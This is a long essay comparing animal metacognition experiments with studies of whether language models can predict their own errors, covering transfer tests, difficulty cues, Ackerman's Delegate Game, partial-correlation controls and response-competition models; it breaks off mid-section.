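The cue can come from outside the task. A sudden noise or an itch might distract a monkey while it studies a picture, and the monkey could learn to decline tests after noises and itches without checking its memory.

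### Changing the cue or randomising it

Hampton controls for such cues with a transfer test, such as moving the dolphin's task to a new range of tones. If the animal still declines the hard trials immediately, the features that changed were not controlling its choice. Foote and Crystal did not run a transfer test with their rats, so the rats may have learned which durations of noise tended to lead to errors. Monkeys passed a transfer test in a 2007 experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace. They bet a large or small number of tokens on each answer before finding out whether it was right, and still bet sensibly when the experimenters moved them from tests of perception to a test of memory.

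An experimenter can also assign difficulty at random, so that no visible cue correlates with it. In a 1998 study that Hampton reviews, J. David Smith and colleagues showed monkeys a list of four polygons, then a single polygon that might or might not have been on the list. The monkeys remembered the first and last polygons better than the middle ones, and declined more tests on the middle ones. They could not have picked out the hard tests by sight, because the experimenters had assigned 101 polygons to the four positions at random and nothing on the screen showed which position a polygon had occupied.

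Transfer tests are informative about animals because experimenters know roughly what an animal has learned about the task and can test it on something new. This is much harder with a language model, which has learned from exam papers, quiz sites and students' complaints that organic chemistry is hard. A researcher can move the test from chemistry to football, but the model has also read a great deal about which football questions people find hard.

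Models pick up this kind of information. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) compared ten models' difficulty estimates for questions from ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, with difficulty scores derived from test-takers' results. The models gave useful rankings of the questions by difficulty but misjudged how hard they were in absolute terms.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, looked for similar information in models' activations before the models began to answer. They used about 4,000 problems from American school mathematics competitions, each with a difficulty score based on students' results. Their linear probes predicted this score with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but probes for a model's own success rate reached only 0.40 to 0.64. Noise may explain part of the gap, since the researchers estimated some success rates from only five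 attempts per problem. Still, the probes for a model's own success predicted its failures better than the human difficulty scores did, so the activations contained information beyond human difficulty.

A successful transfer test on a language model is therefore ambiguous. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a trivia question correctly, using its activations after it had read the question but before it answered. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, which the researchers take as evidence of a deeper signal than quirks of one dataset. The result does count against such quirks, but a probe that detected only a general sense of which facts are obscure would transfer just as well.

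### How far topic alone can go

Topic is the most obvious cue in a question, since a model may be much more accurate on chemistry than on football. Prompt length is another cue. On 444 programming tasks, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used prompt length alone to predict whether a model's code would work, with an AUC of 0.657. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. A linear probe on the model's activations reached 0.881.

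The type of answer also affects difficulty. A model can guess correctly on a yes-or-no question half the time, but it will rarely guess a name, and if the question requires an exact number, a close answer usually counts as wrong. Obscurity is harder to measure. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) estimates how well known a fact is from the popularity of the people, places or things the question mentions.

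A hypothetical example shows how much a single cue can achieve. A model faces 100 chemistry questions, of which it would get 80 right, and 100 football questions, of which it would get 20 right. It declines 20 of the chemistry questions and 80 of the football questions, choosing at random within each topic. The totals are:

| | Would be wrong | Would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | 68 | 32 |
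| Answers | 32 | 68 |

The correlation between declining and error is (68 × 68 − 32 × 32) / (100 × 100), or 0.36. The model is right on 68 per cent of the questions it chooses to answer, against 50 per cent if it had to answer them all. This is a chosen-forced advantage of 18 points, even though within each topic, whether the model declines a question is unrelated to whether it would answer correctly.

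In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to predict which factual questions LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. Their predictor used only an embedding of the question, which is a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and had no access to LLaMA's activations or answers. The embedding came from a text model with 22.7 million parameters, compared with LLaMA's 8 billion. A model that small stores few facts, but its embeddings capture what a question is about. On a dataset called ParaRel, the predictor still reached an AUC of 0.83. LLaMA did very well on some subjects in the dataset and very badly on others, so recognising the subject was often enough to predict whether it would answer correctly.

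When Seo and colleagues trained the question-only predictor on some subject areas and tested it on others, its AUC fell to 0.58. A predictor that used LLaMA's own activations also got worse, falling from 0.89 to 0.70, but its advantage over the question-only predictor grew from about 0.06 to 0.13. LLaMA's activations therefore contained information about its success that the small model could not extract from the question. On another dataset, the question-only predictor still reached 0.62 after the researchers removed yes-or-no questions and separated the subject areas, so it was using another cue that they did not identify.

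### The Delegate Game

Christopher Ackerman designed the Delegate Game, described in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, to find out whether models use more than such cues. A model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a fictional teammate, with the goal of maximising the number of questions the team gets right. The prompt contains 50 earlier questions with the model's own answers. It shows which questions the teammate got right, but not what the teammate answered. In the basic version, it also does not show which of the model's answers were right.

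The teammate gives the model a reason to judge each question carefully, because the more often the teammate is right, the surer the model should be before answering a question itself. The teammate's record is also evidence of how hard the questions are, which may differ from what the model learned in training. The game doesn't require the model to state its confidence, so the model has no reason to produce the kind of confidence statement a person might make.

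Ackerman used two existing question sets. GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice questions that require scientific reasoning, and SimpleQA contains factual questions with short answers. The sets differ in both subject matter and format, so Ackerman made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA to separate the two effects. Seventeen models, released between March 2024 and August 2025, first answered the questions without the option to delegate. Their average accuracy was 48 per cent on the multiple-choice sets and about 23 per cent on the short-answer sets.

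Ackerman then asked whether models delegated the questions they had got wrong in this baseline test, after allowing for cues in the questions:

- For the GPQA questions, the cues were the scientific field and how difficult human raters had found the question.
- For the SimpleQA questions, they were the topic and the type of answer, such as a person or a number.
- For every question, they included its length and the percentage of characters that were not letters.
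- For models that reveal their token probabilities, they also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would answer correctly.

The last of these is the most ambitious. It is meant to measure the model's general sense of what people find hard, including cues that no researcher has thought to list.

### Partial correlation

Ackerman allowed for the cues with partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together once a third has been taken into account. Let D be whether the model delegates a question, E whether it got the question wrong at baseline, and C a cue. If r stands for an ordinary correlation, the partial correlation is

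r(D, E | C) = [r(D, E) − r(D, C) × r(E, C)] / √[(1 − r(D, C)²) × (1 − r(E, C)²)]

In effect, the researcher uses the cue to predict delegation and error separately, then checks whether the parts it failed to predict are still correlated. With several cues, the researcher makes each prediction by regressing on all of them.

In the chemistry and football example, topic has a correlation of 0.6 with both declining and error. The numerator of the formula is therefore 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6, which is zero. This is the right result, because the model could base its decision to decline only on the topic.

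### How the models played

Many models were more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong at baseline, even after Ackerman controlled for the cues. The effect was weak. The highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, so baseline errors accounted for at most about 9 per cent of the variation in delegation that the cues left unexplained. Few models showed a significant effect on all four sets. Newer models tended to do better, so models released since the study may score higher.

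Delegation was more closely related to the entropy of the model's answer probabilities at baseline. The partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which accounts for about a quarter of the remaining variation. Ackerman could calculate the entropy only for multiple-choice questions and for models whose token probabilities were available.

Entropy probably does better because correctness is a crude measure of a model's knowledge. A model that guesses at random among four answers will still be right a quarter of the time, and if it then sensibly delegates that question, the analysis counts the decision as a mistake. Ackerman therefore calls the correlation with correctness a conservative measure. Models were also inconsistent, and when they chose to answer in the game, nearly 30 per cent of their answers differed from their baseline answers.

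The cues often predicted delegation at least as well as baseline correctness or entropy did. Some models also used cues that misled them. Nearly 30 per cent of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher baseline accuracy, so the models delegated more of the questions they were better at. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions that asked for a number, although they did better than average on them.

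These mistakes are good evidence that the models relied on cues. If a model delegates more often on a topic where it makes more errors, it might be using either the topic or a private signal of uncertainty, because both would have the same effect. But a signal that tracked its errors would not lead it to delegate the kind of question it was good at. The 30 per cent figure may exaggerate the problem, however, because it could include cues only slightly related to accuracy.

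When Ackerman let models explain their choices, some mentioned difficulty cues directly. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, said it delegated a question about the exact length of a song partly because the question required precise knowledge it was unlikely to have. Yet it chose to answer an equally specific question about a video game's version numbers, while saying that it lacked confident knowledge of the subject. Such explanations may not reflect what drove the choices.

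Only one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, did better with the teammate than either could have done alone. Its score with the teammate was higher than the better of their individual scores by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. This is a demanding test of how well a model plays, but cues can be enough to pass it. Suppose the model in the chemistry and football example has a teammate who is right half the time on both topics. The model gets 68 of its 100 answers right and the teammate gets 50 of the other 100, so the team scores 59 per cent, whereas either alone would have scored 50.

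### What the controls leave out

Controlling for topic worked perfectly in the example because topic was the only cue and the researcher had recorded it without error. Suppose instead that one question in ten has the wrong topic label. The recorded topic then correlates at only 0.48 with both declining and error, and the partial correlation is (0.36 − 0.23) / (1 − 0.23), or about 0.17. The researcher would find a modest sign of introspection in a model that used only the topic.

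Broad labels cause the same problem as wrong ones. If "chemistry" covers both school chemistry and current research, a model can still tell the easy questions from the hard ones. Cues may also work in combination. For example, a model might do badly on questions with numerical answers in history but well on them in chemistry. An analysis that includes topic and answer type as separate variables will miss this unless the researcher also includes their interaction.

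No list of measured cues will include every public cue, so the correlation that remains after the controls combines the effects of private access and unmeasured cues. It is best read as an upper limit on what private access contributes. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, similarly describes its highest correlation before controls, 0.32, as "something of a maximum value", and accepts that unknown cues could reduce the controlled results further.

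The limit is not strict, because it applies to the measured correlation, and a model could judge its own uncertainty better than its correlation with correctness suggests. The controls may also remove some private access along with the cues. A model asked how many graduates would know an answer might judge partly by how readily it can produce the answer itself. Its estimate would then contain some private information, which the analysis would treat as a public cue.

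Ackerman acknowledges that the controls may be incomplete, and considers whether developers have trained models to know which kinds of question they are good at. One reply is that models from several developers succeed at the game, so particular training methods are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Another is that models do just as well on obscure factual questions, which developers are unlikely to have prepared them for. Ackerman also reports a smaller effect in a version where the model outputs only a decision to answer or delegate, but this result is more relevant to response competition than to cues.

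The success on obscure facts is good evidence against the idea that developers taught models about their own strengths. It is weaker evidence against the idea that models use a general sense of obscurity, from which a model could infer that few sources give the length of a minor song. The estimate of how many graduates would know the answer should capture some of this obscurity, but its lowest category is "under 5 per cent", and many obscure facts may fall into it. Some of these facts will appear on hundreds of web pages and others on only one, which greatly affects whether a language model knows them but hardly affects whether the average graduate does.

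Comparing the game with simpler tests gives Ackerman better support. When models stated how confident they were, their ratings depended more on the cues, and usually less on entropy, than their choices in the game did. In another version, models could pass on a question but had no teammate, and their choices more closely followed their estimates of what graduates would know than they did in the Delegate Game. The teammate therefore seems to reduce models' reliance on cues, though it does not remove it.

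### Confidence as a measure of general difficulty

A difficult question might raise the entropy of a model's answer probabilities and separately lead the model to delegate. Entropy and delegation would then be correlated even if entropy had no influence on the decision. This problem remains even though entropy looks like better evidence of private access than correctness does, because nobody can calculate a model's entropy from the question.

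Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, found that models tend to be more uncertain about problems that other models get wrong. They had models attempt competition mathematics problems repeatedly, and one of their measures of uncertainty was the entropy across a model's different answers to the same problem. This entropy had a correlation of about 0.51 with the other models' failure rate, which was their measure of difficulty. The correlation was still about 0.44 among problems that the model itself got right, so a model's uncertainty reflects how hard a problem is for models in general, and not just whether that model will fail.

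Human ratings only partly control for this kind of difficulty. Bao and colleagues found that models' failure rates correlated with human difficulty scores at only 0.35 and 0.54 on their two sets of problems. A better control is the share of the other 16 models that got each question right, and Ackerman's baseline tests contain the data for it. Another option is to control for an embedding of the whole question instead of a handful of labels, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* does.

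Shared difficulty also complicates the comparison between a model and an outside observer. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of about 70 billion parameters to predict, from the question alone, whether a given model would answer correctly. Neither model predicted its own success noticeably better than the other did. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6 per cent accuracy, while Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 per cent accuracy. This is weaker evidence against private access than it seems, because Llama answered 78.3 per cent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

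*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a more sensitive design, training probes to predict a target model's success from either its own activations or those of a second model reading the same question. Across all questions, the second model's activations were usually about as informative. But the two models both succeeded or both failed on roughly 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones, so any sign that the second model would fail was also a good sign that the target model would.

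Ashuach and colleagues compared two models on questions that only one of them answered correctly. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5 per cent better than the other model's activations did, but there was no such advantage in mathematics. The gap may overstate what a model's own activations add. On these questions one model succeeds only when the other fails, so signs of the other model's own success are misleading. But its activations can mislead in this way only if they contain information about its own success in particular, so some of the information is still specific to one model. The experiment does not test whether models use this information when they decide to decline a question.

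A model could also judge its chances well from a record of its past performance. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model solves a task and states its confidence. A program then finds the 50 past cases most similar in task and stated confidence, and calculates how often the model was right in them. The model also reads these cases and revises its confidence. The final estimate is the average of the revised confidence and the past success rate. In 23 of 24 comparisons, this estimate distinguished successes from failures at least as well as checking whether ten separate attempts agreed.

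Much of this information is public, because anyone with the record could calculate the success rate, but the stated confidence may still contain private information. Zhang and colleagues found that another model's record usually worked nearly as well as the model's own, but failed where the two models made different mistakes. In those cases, general difficulty is no longer a good guide to what a particular model knows.

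### Randomising what a model knows

Researchers could avoid listing every cue by deciding at random which facts a model knows, as Smith and colleagues randomised the positions of their polygons. They might invent 1,000 facts about fictional villages, split them at random into two halves, and train one copy of a model on each half. They would then ask both copies about all 1,000 facts, with the option to decline.

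Each question would have the same topic, length, answer type and apparent obscurity for both copies. These cues could lead both copies to decline the same questions, but they could not explain why each copy declined the half it had not learned. For that to happen, training would have to have changed something inside the copies. The change need not be a representation of their own knowledge, because each copy might just recognise the village names from its training.

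## Competition between answering and declining

A copy of the model that had never learned about a village might decline questions about it simply because no answer had a high probability, which would be an example of response competition.

In 2008, J. David Smith and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model. Crystal and Foote then used it to argue that none of the existing opt-out experiments required a second-order representation. Smith's group disagreed. Beran (2019) recalls that they accepted that low-level mechanisms might explain some early results, but did not accept that every experimental approach had this weakness.

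### A constant tendency to decline

The model simulates the experiment in which Foote and Crystal's rats classified noises as short or long. It places the noises on a scale of 71 steps, from 2 seconds at step 1 to 8 seconds at step 71, with each step 2 per cent longer than the last. Noises below step 36, which is 4 seconds, are short. Each trial has four stages:

1. The simulated rat hears the noise imprecisely. Its impression is the true step plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 18 steps.
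2. The impression gives each answer a strength. The strength of "short" is e^(−0.098 × d), where d is the number of steps between the impression and the shortest noise. The strength of "long" follows the same formula, measured from the longest noise.
3. Declining has a strength of 0.110, whatever the noise.
4. The rat makes the response with the greatest strength. If it cannot decline, it compares only "short" and "long".

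The second stage reflects the common finding that an animal's tendency to make a learned response falls roughly exponentially as stimuli become less similar to the one it was trained on. The third stage reflects the rats' rewards, since declining always earned three pellets.

For example, if a noise seems to be at step 10, "short" has a strength of 0.41 and "long" has almost none, so the rat answers "short". If the noise seems to be at step 30, "short" has a strength of only 0.06 and "long" 0.02. Declining has a strength of 0.110, which is higher than both, so the rat declines, although it would answer "short" if it had to answer.

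The model's behaviour on four short noises follows from these values:

| Length of noise | Declines | Correct when it chose to answer | Correct when it had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 seconds | 10% | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| 2.4 seconds | 23% | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| 3.0 seconds | 38% | 89.8% | 79.8% |
| 3.6 seconds | 50% | 67.2% | 60.9% |

The simulated rat declines more often as the noises get harder to classify, and it is more accurate when it chooses to answer than when it is forced to. This advantage grows from 2 points to 10 as difficulty increases, then shrinks to 6 points at 3.6 seconds, because even a strong impression is often wrong so close to the boundary. The model therefore meets both parts of the usual standard over most of the range.

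The advantage arises because the effect of a hearing error depends on its direction. If a 3-second noise seems shorter than it is, the rat has a strong impression of a short noise and answers correctly. If the noise seems longer than it is, the impression usually falls in the middle of the scale, so the rat declines. The rat doesn't need to know that it misheard the noise or how reliable its hearing is.

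Crystal and Foote distinguish this explanation from the older idea that animals learn to decline particular stimuli. A transfer test can rule out the older idea but not this explanation, because a constant tendency to decline would carry over to any new stimulus.

*Animal Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009) describes a 1997 experiment by Shields and colleagues in which rhesus monkeys judged whether two rectangles contained dots of the same density. The experimenters varied the densities, so no particular density signalled a hard trial. The monkeys declined most often near the border between "same" and "different", and their responses correlated at 0.98 with those of people doing the same task. This is good evidence that they had not learned to decline particular displays. However, a slight difference between the rectangles could have made the tendencies to answer "same" and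 "different" both weaker than the tendency to decline.

### Fading memories

Crystal and Foote apply the model to Hampton's monkeys by replacing the noise with a memory trace, whose strength falls exponentially during the delay. The tendency to take the test depends on the strength of the trace, while the tendency to decline stays constant.

Suppose the trace halves in strength every 25 seconds and declining has a strength of 0.1. The trace has a strength of 0.71 after 12.5 seconds, 0.25 after 50 seconds and 0.06 after 100 seconds. The monkey therefore takes the test after delays of 50 seconds or less and declines it after 100 seconds or more. If some pictures leave stronger traces than others, the monkey will also tend to take tests on the pictures it remembers better, which produces a chosen-forced advantage.

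Crystal and Foote explain the trials without a picture in the same way. The monkey had last seen a picture on the previous trial, so its memory trace would have had a very long time to fade. The tendency to take the test would then be weaker than the tendency to decline, so the monkey would decline without noticing that it had nothing to remember.

In the model, "short", "long" and declining compete directly, but in the experiments the rats and monkeys chose whether to take the test before they could answer it. A strong memory therefore had to favour a separate action, such as touching the symbol for taking the test. The monkeys could have learned this because taking the test with a strong memory usually earned a peanut. But the memory would then be a cue for deciding whether to take the test, which is closer to a judgement about memory than direct competition between answers is.

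Crystal and Foote argue that making two responses based on one memory trace does not require two kinds of representation. They add that all representations are internal. If responding to an internal trace were enough for metacognition, touching the remembered picture in the test would be metacognitive too.

Smith and colleagues think this approach blurs important differences. They consider responding to the dimness of a memory very different from avoiding an unpleasant stimulus, and they think the sophistication of a judgement matters when interpreting uncertainty about it. If an animal could report being unsure whether a proof of God's existence was circular, they say, nobody would claim that a stimulus controlled the report. This is true, but it does not show that declining a sophisticated judgement requires a second-order representation. Someone might withhold an answer simply because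 they find neither "circular" nor "not circular" convincing.

### Declining without a reward

The model requires animals to have some reason for a constant tendency to decline. Hampton's monkeys and the rats had one, because declining always earned them food. Smith and Schull's rats earned nothing by declining, and they did not decline on the hard trials.

Beran and colleagues removed the food reward for declining in a 2006 experiment with two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys saw between one and nine dots and moved a joystick to indicate whether there were fewer or more than a central number, which the experimenters changed from time to time. A correct answer earned a food pellet, and a wrong one brought a 20-second time-out. The monkeys could decline by moving the joystick down to a question mark, which ended the trial but brought no food, hint or easier trial. They still declined most often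 when the number of dots was close to the central number.

Crystal and Foote identify two remaining sources of reward. The monkeys had earned food by moving the joystick down in earlier experiments, so they may have kept a slight tendency to move it down. Declining also avoids the risk of a time-out, so it can bring the next pellet sooner. Crystal and Foote tested the second idea by simulating the experiment with different constant strengths for declining between 0 and 1. Food per minute peaked at an intermediate strength, so a monkey could have adjusted its tendency to decline according to how fast food arrived.

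A simpler example shows why. Suppose every trial takes 3 seconds before any time-out, and the monkey always gets the easy half right but can only guess between two answers on the hard half. A guess earns half a pellet on average and takes 13 seconds, including an average time-out of 10 seconds. If the monkey answers every trial, it earns 1.5 pellets every 16 seconds, or about 5.6 a minute. If it declines the hard trials, it earns one pellet every 6 seconds, or 10 a minute. If it declines everything, it earns none.

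Smith and colleagues reply that declining brings food sooner only if the monkey declines the right trials, and they argue that this requires it to already have some way to monitor difficulty or the risk of error. But in the model, the monkey can decline the right trials simply because its tendencies to answer are weaker on hard trials. The rate of food only has to set the overall strength of the tendency to decline, and the monkey declines when that tendency is stronger than its tendencies to answer.

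Another of their arguments is more persuasive. If declining required only simple associations, pigeons should do it well, since they learn associations readily and have received food for declining. Yet they have not reliably passed opt-out tests. Capuchins rarely declined in the dots task, and five of the six still hardly did after the experimenters gave them good reason to by lengthening the time-out to 90 seconds and removing the easiest trials. Later capuchins did decline when they had six options and guessing was riskier. A defender of the model could say that some species need a larger incentive, but the model doesn't predict how large.

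### Delayed feedback

Smith and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment in which monkeys could not tell from the feedback which of their answers had been wrong. The monkeys classified displays as sparse or dense in blocks of four trials. At the end of each block, they received all the food they had earned, followed by all their time-outs. One of the two monkeys still declined the displays that were difficult for it.

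This monkey misplaced the border between sparse and dense displays. There were 26 levels of density and the correct border was between levels 13 and 14, but the monkey switched from "sparse" to "dense" at about level 9. When it answered, it was right 95 per cent of the time at level 6 and only 24 per cent at level 13. Yet it declined equally often at both levels, and its declines were centred on its own border. A monkey that had learned to avoid displays on which it lost food would have declined much more often at level 13.

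The result is strong evidence against a version of the model in which past errors weaken the tendency to answer, but much weaker evidence against response competition in general, because the monkey declined most when it was about equally inclined to answer "sparse" and "dense". Crystal and Foote point out that the monkey's tendency to give each answer must still have varied with density, or it could not have done the task.

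The monkey could have learned these strengths from the easiest displays. Smith and colleagues note that it received brief, immediate feedback on the two extremes of each new range of densities. It might have generalised from these extremes towards the middle, like the simulated rat, although the model would also have to explain why "dense" attracted it over more of the range. In later experiments, monkeys switched from judging density to judging the length of lines or the shape of ellipses, and still declined appropriately when feedback was delayed. They therefore probably did not rely on associations with particular displays, but any task they could learn would give them answers of varying strength.

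### What a model's fit can establish

Smith and colleagues also argue that a simple model can fit an animal's behaviour without showing that the process behind it is simple. Many models of opt-out tasks use signal detection theory, in which the subject places each trial on a scale and divides the scale into regions, one for each response. Such a model would fit equally well whether the subject was a rat with competing habits or a person who consciously felt unsure and could say so.

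In the 2008 model, an answer's strength, e^(−0.098 × d), falls below 0.110 when d is greater than about 22.5 steps. The simulated rat therefore declines whenever its impression is between about 23.5 and 48.5 on the scale. Smith's group had chosen 0.098 and 0.110 to match the behaviour of a second simulated rat, which was meant to represent an animal that monitored its uncertainty. That rat declined whenever its impression fell between steps 23 and 49. The two rats' results differed by only 0.4 percentage points on average because they followed almost the same rule.

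The model's success shows that the usual two-part standard cannot distinguish a rat that compares the strengths of its responses from one that judges its own uncertainty. This supports Crystal and Foote's criticism of the standard, but it does not show which of the two a real rat does. Crystal and Foote also apply Morgan's canon and prefer the simpler mechanism, but both explanations predict the results of these experiments, so the results are not evidence for one over the other.

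### Competition between tokens

A language model choosing between answers A to D and option E, which means declining, could work very much like the simulated rat. Suppose that E always has a logit of 1. On a question the model knows, the answers have logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0, so the probability of declining is

p(E) = e¹ / (e⁴ + e⁰ + e⁰ + e⁰ + e¹) = 2.72 / 60.32

or about 4.5 per cent. On a question it does not know, the answers have logits of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The probability of declining is now 2.72 / 10.43, or about 26 per cent, while the best answer has only 21 per cent. Declining has become the top choice, although its own logit has not changed.

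Researchers often run language models at temperature zero, where the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. The rat model uses the same winner-take-all rule. Under this rule, the language model would answer the first question and decline the second without representing how uncertain it was.

The example assumes that E's logit does not vary with the question. It could still vary with the instructions or between models, much as an animal's tendency to decline depends on its history of rewards. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman found that almost all the models delegated more when the teammate was more accurate. But some were very reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models were significantly biased towards answering in all but one of the comparisons. Ackerman suggests that the later stages of training, which shape how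 a model interacts with users, may be responsible.

A low logit for declining would have this effect. If E's logit were −1 instead of 1, the probability of declining would be about 0.6 per cent on the first question and 4.6 per cent on the second. The model would still be more likely to decline the second question, whose answer it had not learned, but at temperature zero it would answer both. A model that never declines may therefore have as much information about its likely errors as one that declines often.

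If E's logit rises on questions the model cannot answer, constant competition is not the whole explanation. The rise might come from a public cue, such as a topic the model has learned to treat as hard, or from an internal signal of uncertainty. Researchers with access to a model's logits can look for such a rise, but they would have to measure E's logit against a reference, such as the average logit of the whole vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

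Competition also depends on how high the answers' logits are, not just how close together they are. If all four answers had a logit of 3, their entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum, but the model's probability of declining would be only about 3 per cent. Response competition can therefore explain why models decline questions they are uncertain about, but only if uncertainty also lowers the answers' logits relative to E's.

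Researchers could test this explanation by comparing questions with the same entropy but different average answer logits, again measured against a reference. If E's logit is constant, the model should decline more often when the answ
logits are lower. If it declines equally often, E's logit must vary from question to question.

### Opt-out tasks for artificial agents

In *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025) gave an opt-out task to deep reinforcement learning agents and vision-language models. The agents are neural networks that learn through trial and error which actions bring rewards, and the vision-language models take images as well as text. The systems had to learn to tell apart two stimuli of varying similarity. They received a reward for a right answer and a punishment for a wrong one, and could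 also decline to answer.

The researchers measured how often each system declined and how this varied with the similarity of the stimuli. They found "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their own uncertainty when making risky decisions.

However, response competition also predicts that an agent will decline more often as the stimuli become more alike. Many reinforcement learning agents estimate how much reward each action will bring and choose the action with the highest estimate. If declining brings no reward or punishment, the estimate for declining should settle at 0 for every pair of stimuli. As in the example of the macaque weighing food against a wait, the estimate for the better answer falls below 0 when that answer is too likely to be wrong, and the agent declines. The agent's estimates are about rewards, so this explanation is first-order.

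Reinforcement learning agents have an important advantage over monkeys as subjects because researchers can control everything the agents have been rewarded for. An agent trained from scratch has no old habit of moving a joystick down. Researchers could also give the task to a program that contains only the four stages of the rat model, and see whether the trained agents do anything that the program cannot.

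### Separating the decision from the answer

The standard remedy for response competition is to make the subject decide whether to take a test before it can answer. Inman and Shettleworth required this, and Hampton did it. The ordinary Delegate Game does not make the subject decide first, so answering and delegating compete directly.

Ackerman accepts that this competition could affect delegation without any introspection. It could partly explain why delegation was more closely related to the entropy of the baseline answers than to their correctness. The logits of the answer letters determine that entropy, and the same letters compete with the delegation token during the game.

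The short-answer questions provide weak evidence against this explanation. Here the delegation token competes with the first token of a written answer, which may reveal little about how sure the model is of the rest. If competition between output tokens explained most of the effect, delegation should have followed baseline correctness less closely on these questions. Ackerman found no significant difference between the two formats, but with a p-value of 0.08, a difference is still possible.

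Ackerman also designed a version of the game that separates deciding whether to answer from answering. The model sees the question and outputs only a token for "answer" or "delegate". If it chooses to answer, it sees the question again and answers it. Delegation still generally correlated with baseline entropy after controls for difficulty cues, but the effect was smaller than in the ordinary game.

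This result shows that competition between output tokens cannot explain the whole effect, since no answer token was available when the model decided. The effect may have shrunk because competition had inflated the original one, or because the awkward instructions confused the models, as Ackerman suggests. Ackerman also tested only some of the models that had already shown the effect, and models selected for high scores tend to score somewhat lower on a second test because some of them were lucky on the first.

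Competition could also take place inside the network before the model outputs anything. The model has the whole question when it decides, so it may already have begun to form an answer. Suppose that the logit of "answer" equals the internal support for the strongest candidate answer, while the logit of "delegate" is always 1. The model then delegates with a probability of about 5 per cent when support is 4, and about 55 per cent when support is 0.8. This resembles Crystal and Foote's account of Hampton's monkeys, in which a strong memory directly favours taking the test.

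Some models can produce answers to questions they decline. When xAI's Grok 3 delegated factual questions, it sometimes added what it would have answered, and that answer often matched its baseline answer. But it wrote these remarks after delegating, so they do not show that it had formed an answer before deciding to delegate.

Researchers could reduce internal competition by revealing less of the test before the decision. For example, they could show a multiple-choice question but withhold the four options, so that the model could not yet favour any letter, though it might still form an answer in words. If they withheld the question too and gave only its topic, no particular answer could compete with delegating, but the model would have only public cues to base its decision on. Hampton could hide the test from his monkeys because they had already seen the picture they needed to remember.

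Whether an internal competition is first-order depends on how the candidate answers influence the decision. The model seems unlikely to have a separate link from each possible answer to the "answer" token, because it can play the game with obscure facts that it has probably never had to answer or delegate before. A more general mechanism would have to respond to the support for the strongest candidate, whatever that candidate was. It could do so without representing that support, as when a strong memory makes a monkey more likely to take a test. Alternatively, the network could contain a separate state that represents the support. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to change the model's internal activations and observe how its decisions change, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* does.

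## Familiarity and other cues produced by the system itself

When a monkey isn't strongly drawn to any answer, it may hesitate, and it could learn to decline whenever it hesitates. Hampton calls this behavioural cue association. The hesitation works as a cue, like a difficult tone or an obscure topic, except that the animal produces it.

### Wavering and slow responses

Hampton notes that monkeys commonly look back and forth between the pictures in a memory test before choosing one. Animals also tend to respond more slowly on trials they get wrong. Neither behavior shows that an animal knows it is unsure, because an animal with no strong tendency to respond will take longer to act and may do other things in the meantime. This could explain why the dolphin Natua waggled his head on hard trials.

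Suppose a monkey responds within a second on 80 trials in 100 and gets 76 of them right. On the other 20 it takes longer and gets only 10 right. If it learns to decline any trial it hasn't answered within a second, its accuracy on the trials it answers rises from 86 to 95 per cent. The monkey's slowness is a public cue because an experimenter with a stopwatch could use it to pick out the same trials, although nobody could find it by examining the test.

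Testing an animal on a new task does not rule out this explanation. The monkeys that passed Kornell, Son and Terrace's transfer test were wrong more often when they answered slowly, and they made small bets more often after slow answers. Slow answers are probably less accurate in both perception and memory tests, so a habit of betting little after a slow answer would carry over to the new task.

Response times might also explain a puzzle in the 1998 experiment with polygons. Both monkeys declined most often when the test polygon had not been on the list. This made sense for Abel, who did poorly on those trials, but Baker did well on them and had no reason to decline. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker still responded slowly to new polygons. If so, he may have been declining because he was slow, not because his memory was weak.

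Making the subject decide before the test appears, as Hampton did in 2001, rules out both this explanation and response competition, but only if the experimenter hides the test. In a 2008 study by Suda-King, subjects chose before the final test began but could already see what it would contain.

### A language model's own words

A language model's behavioural cues are the hedges, answers and reasoning it has already written, which it can read as part of its input.

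Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's written reasoning helps. They used a version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that they had trained to judge whether it could answer a question. They defined its judgement as

J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

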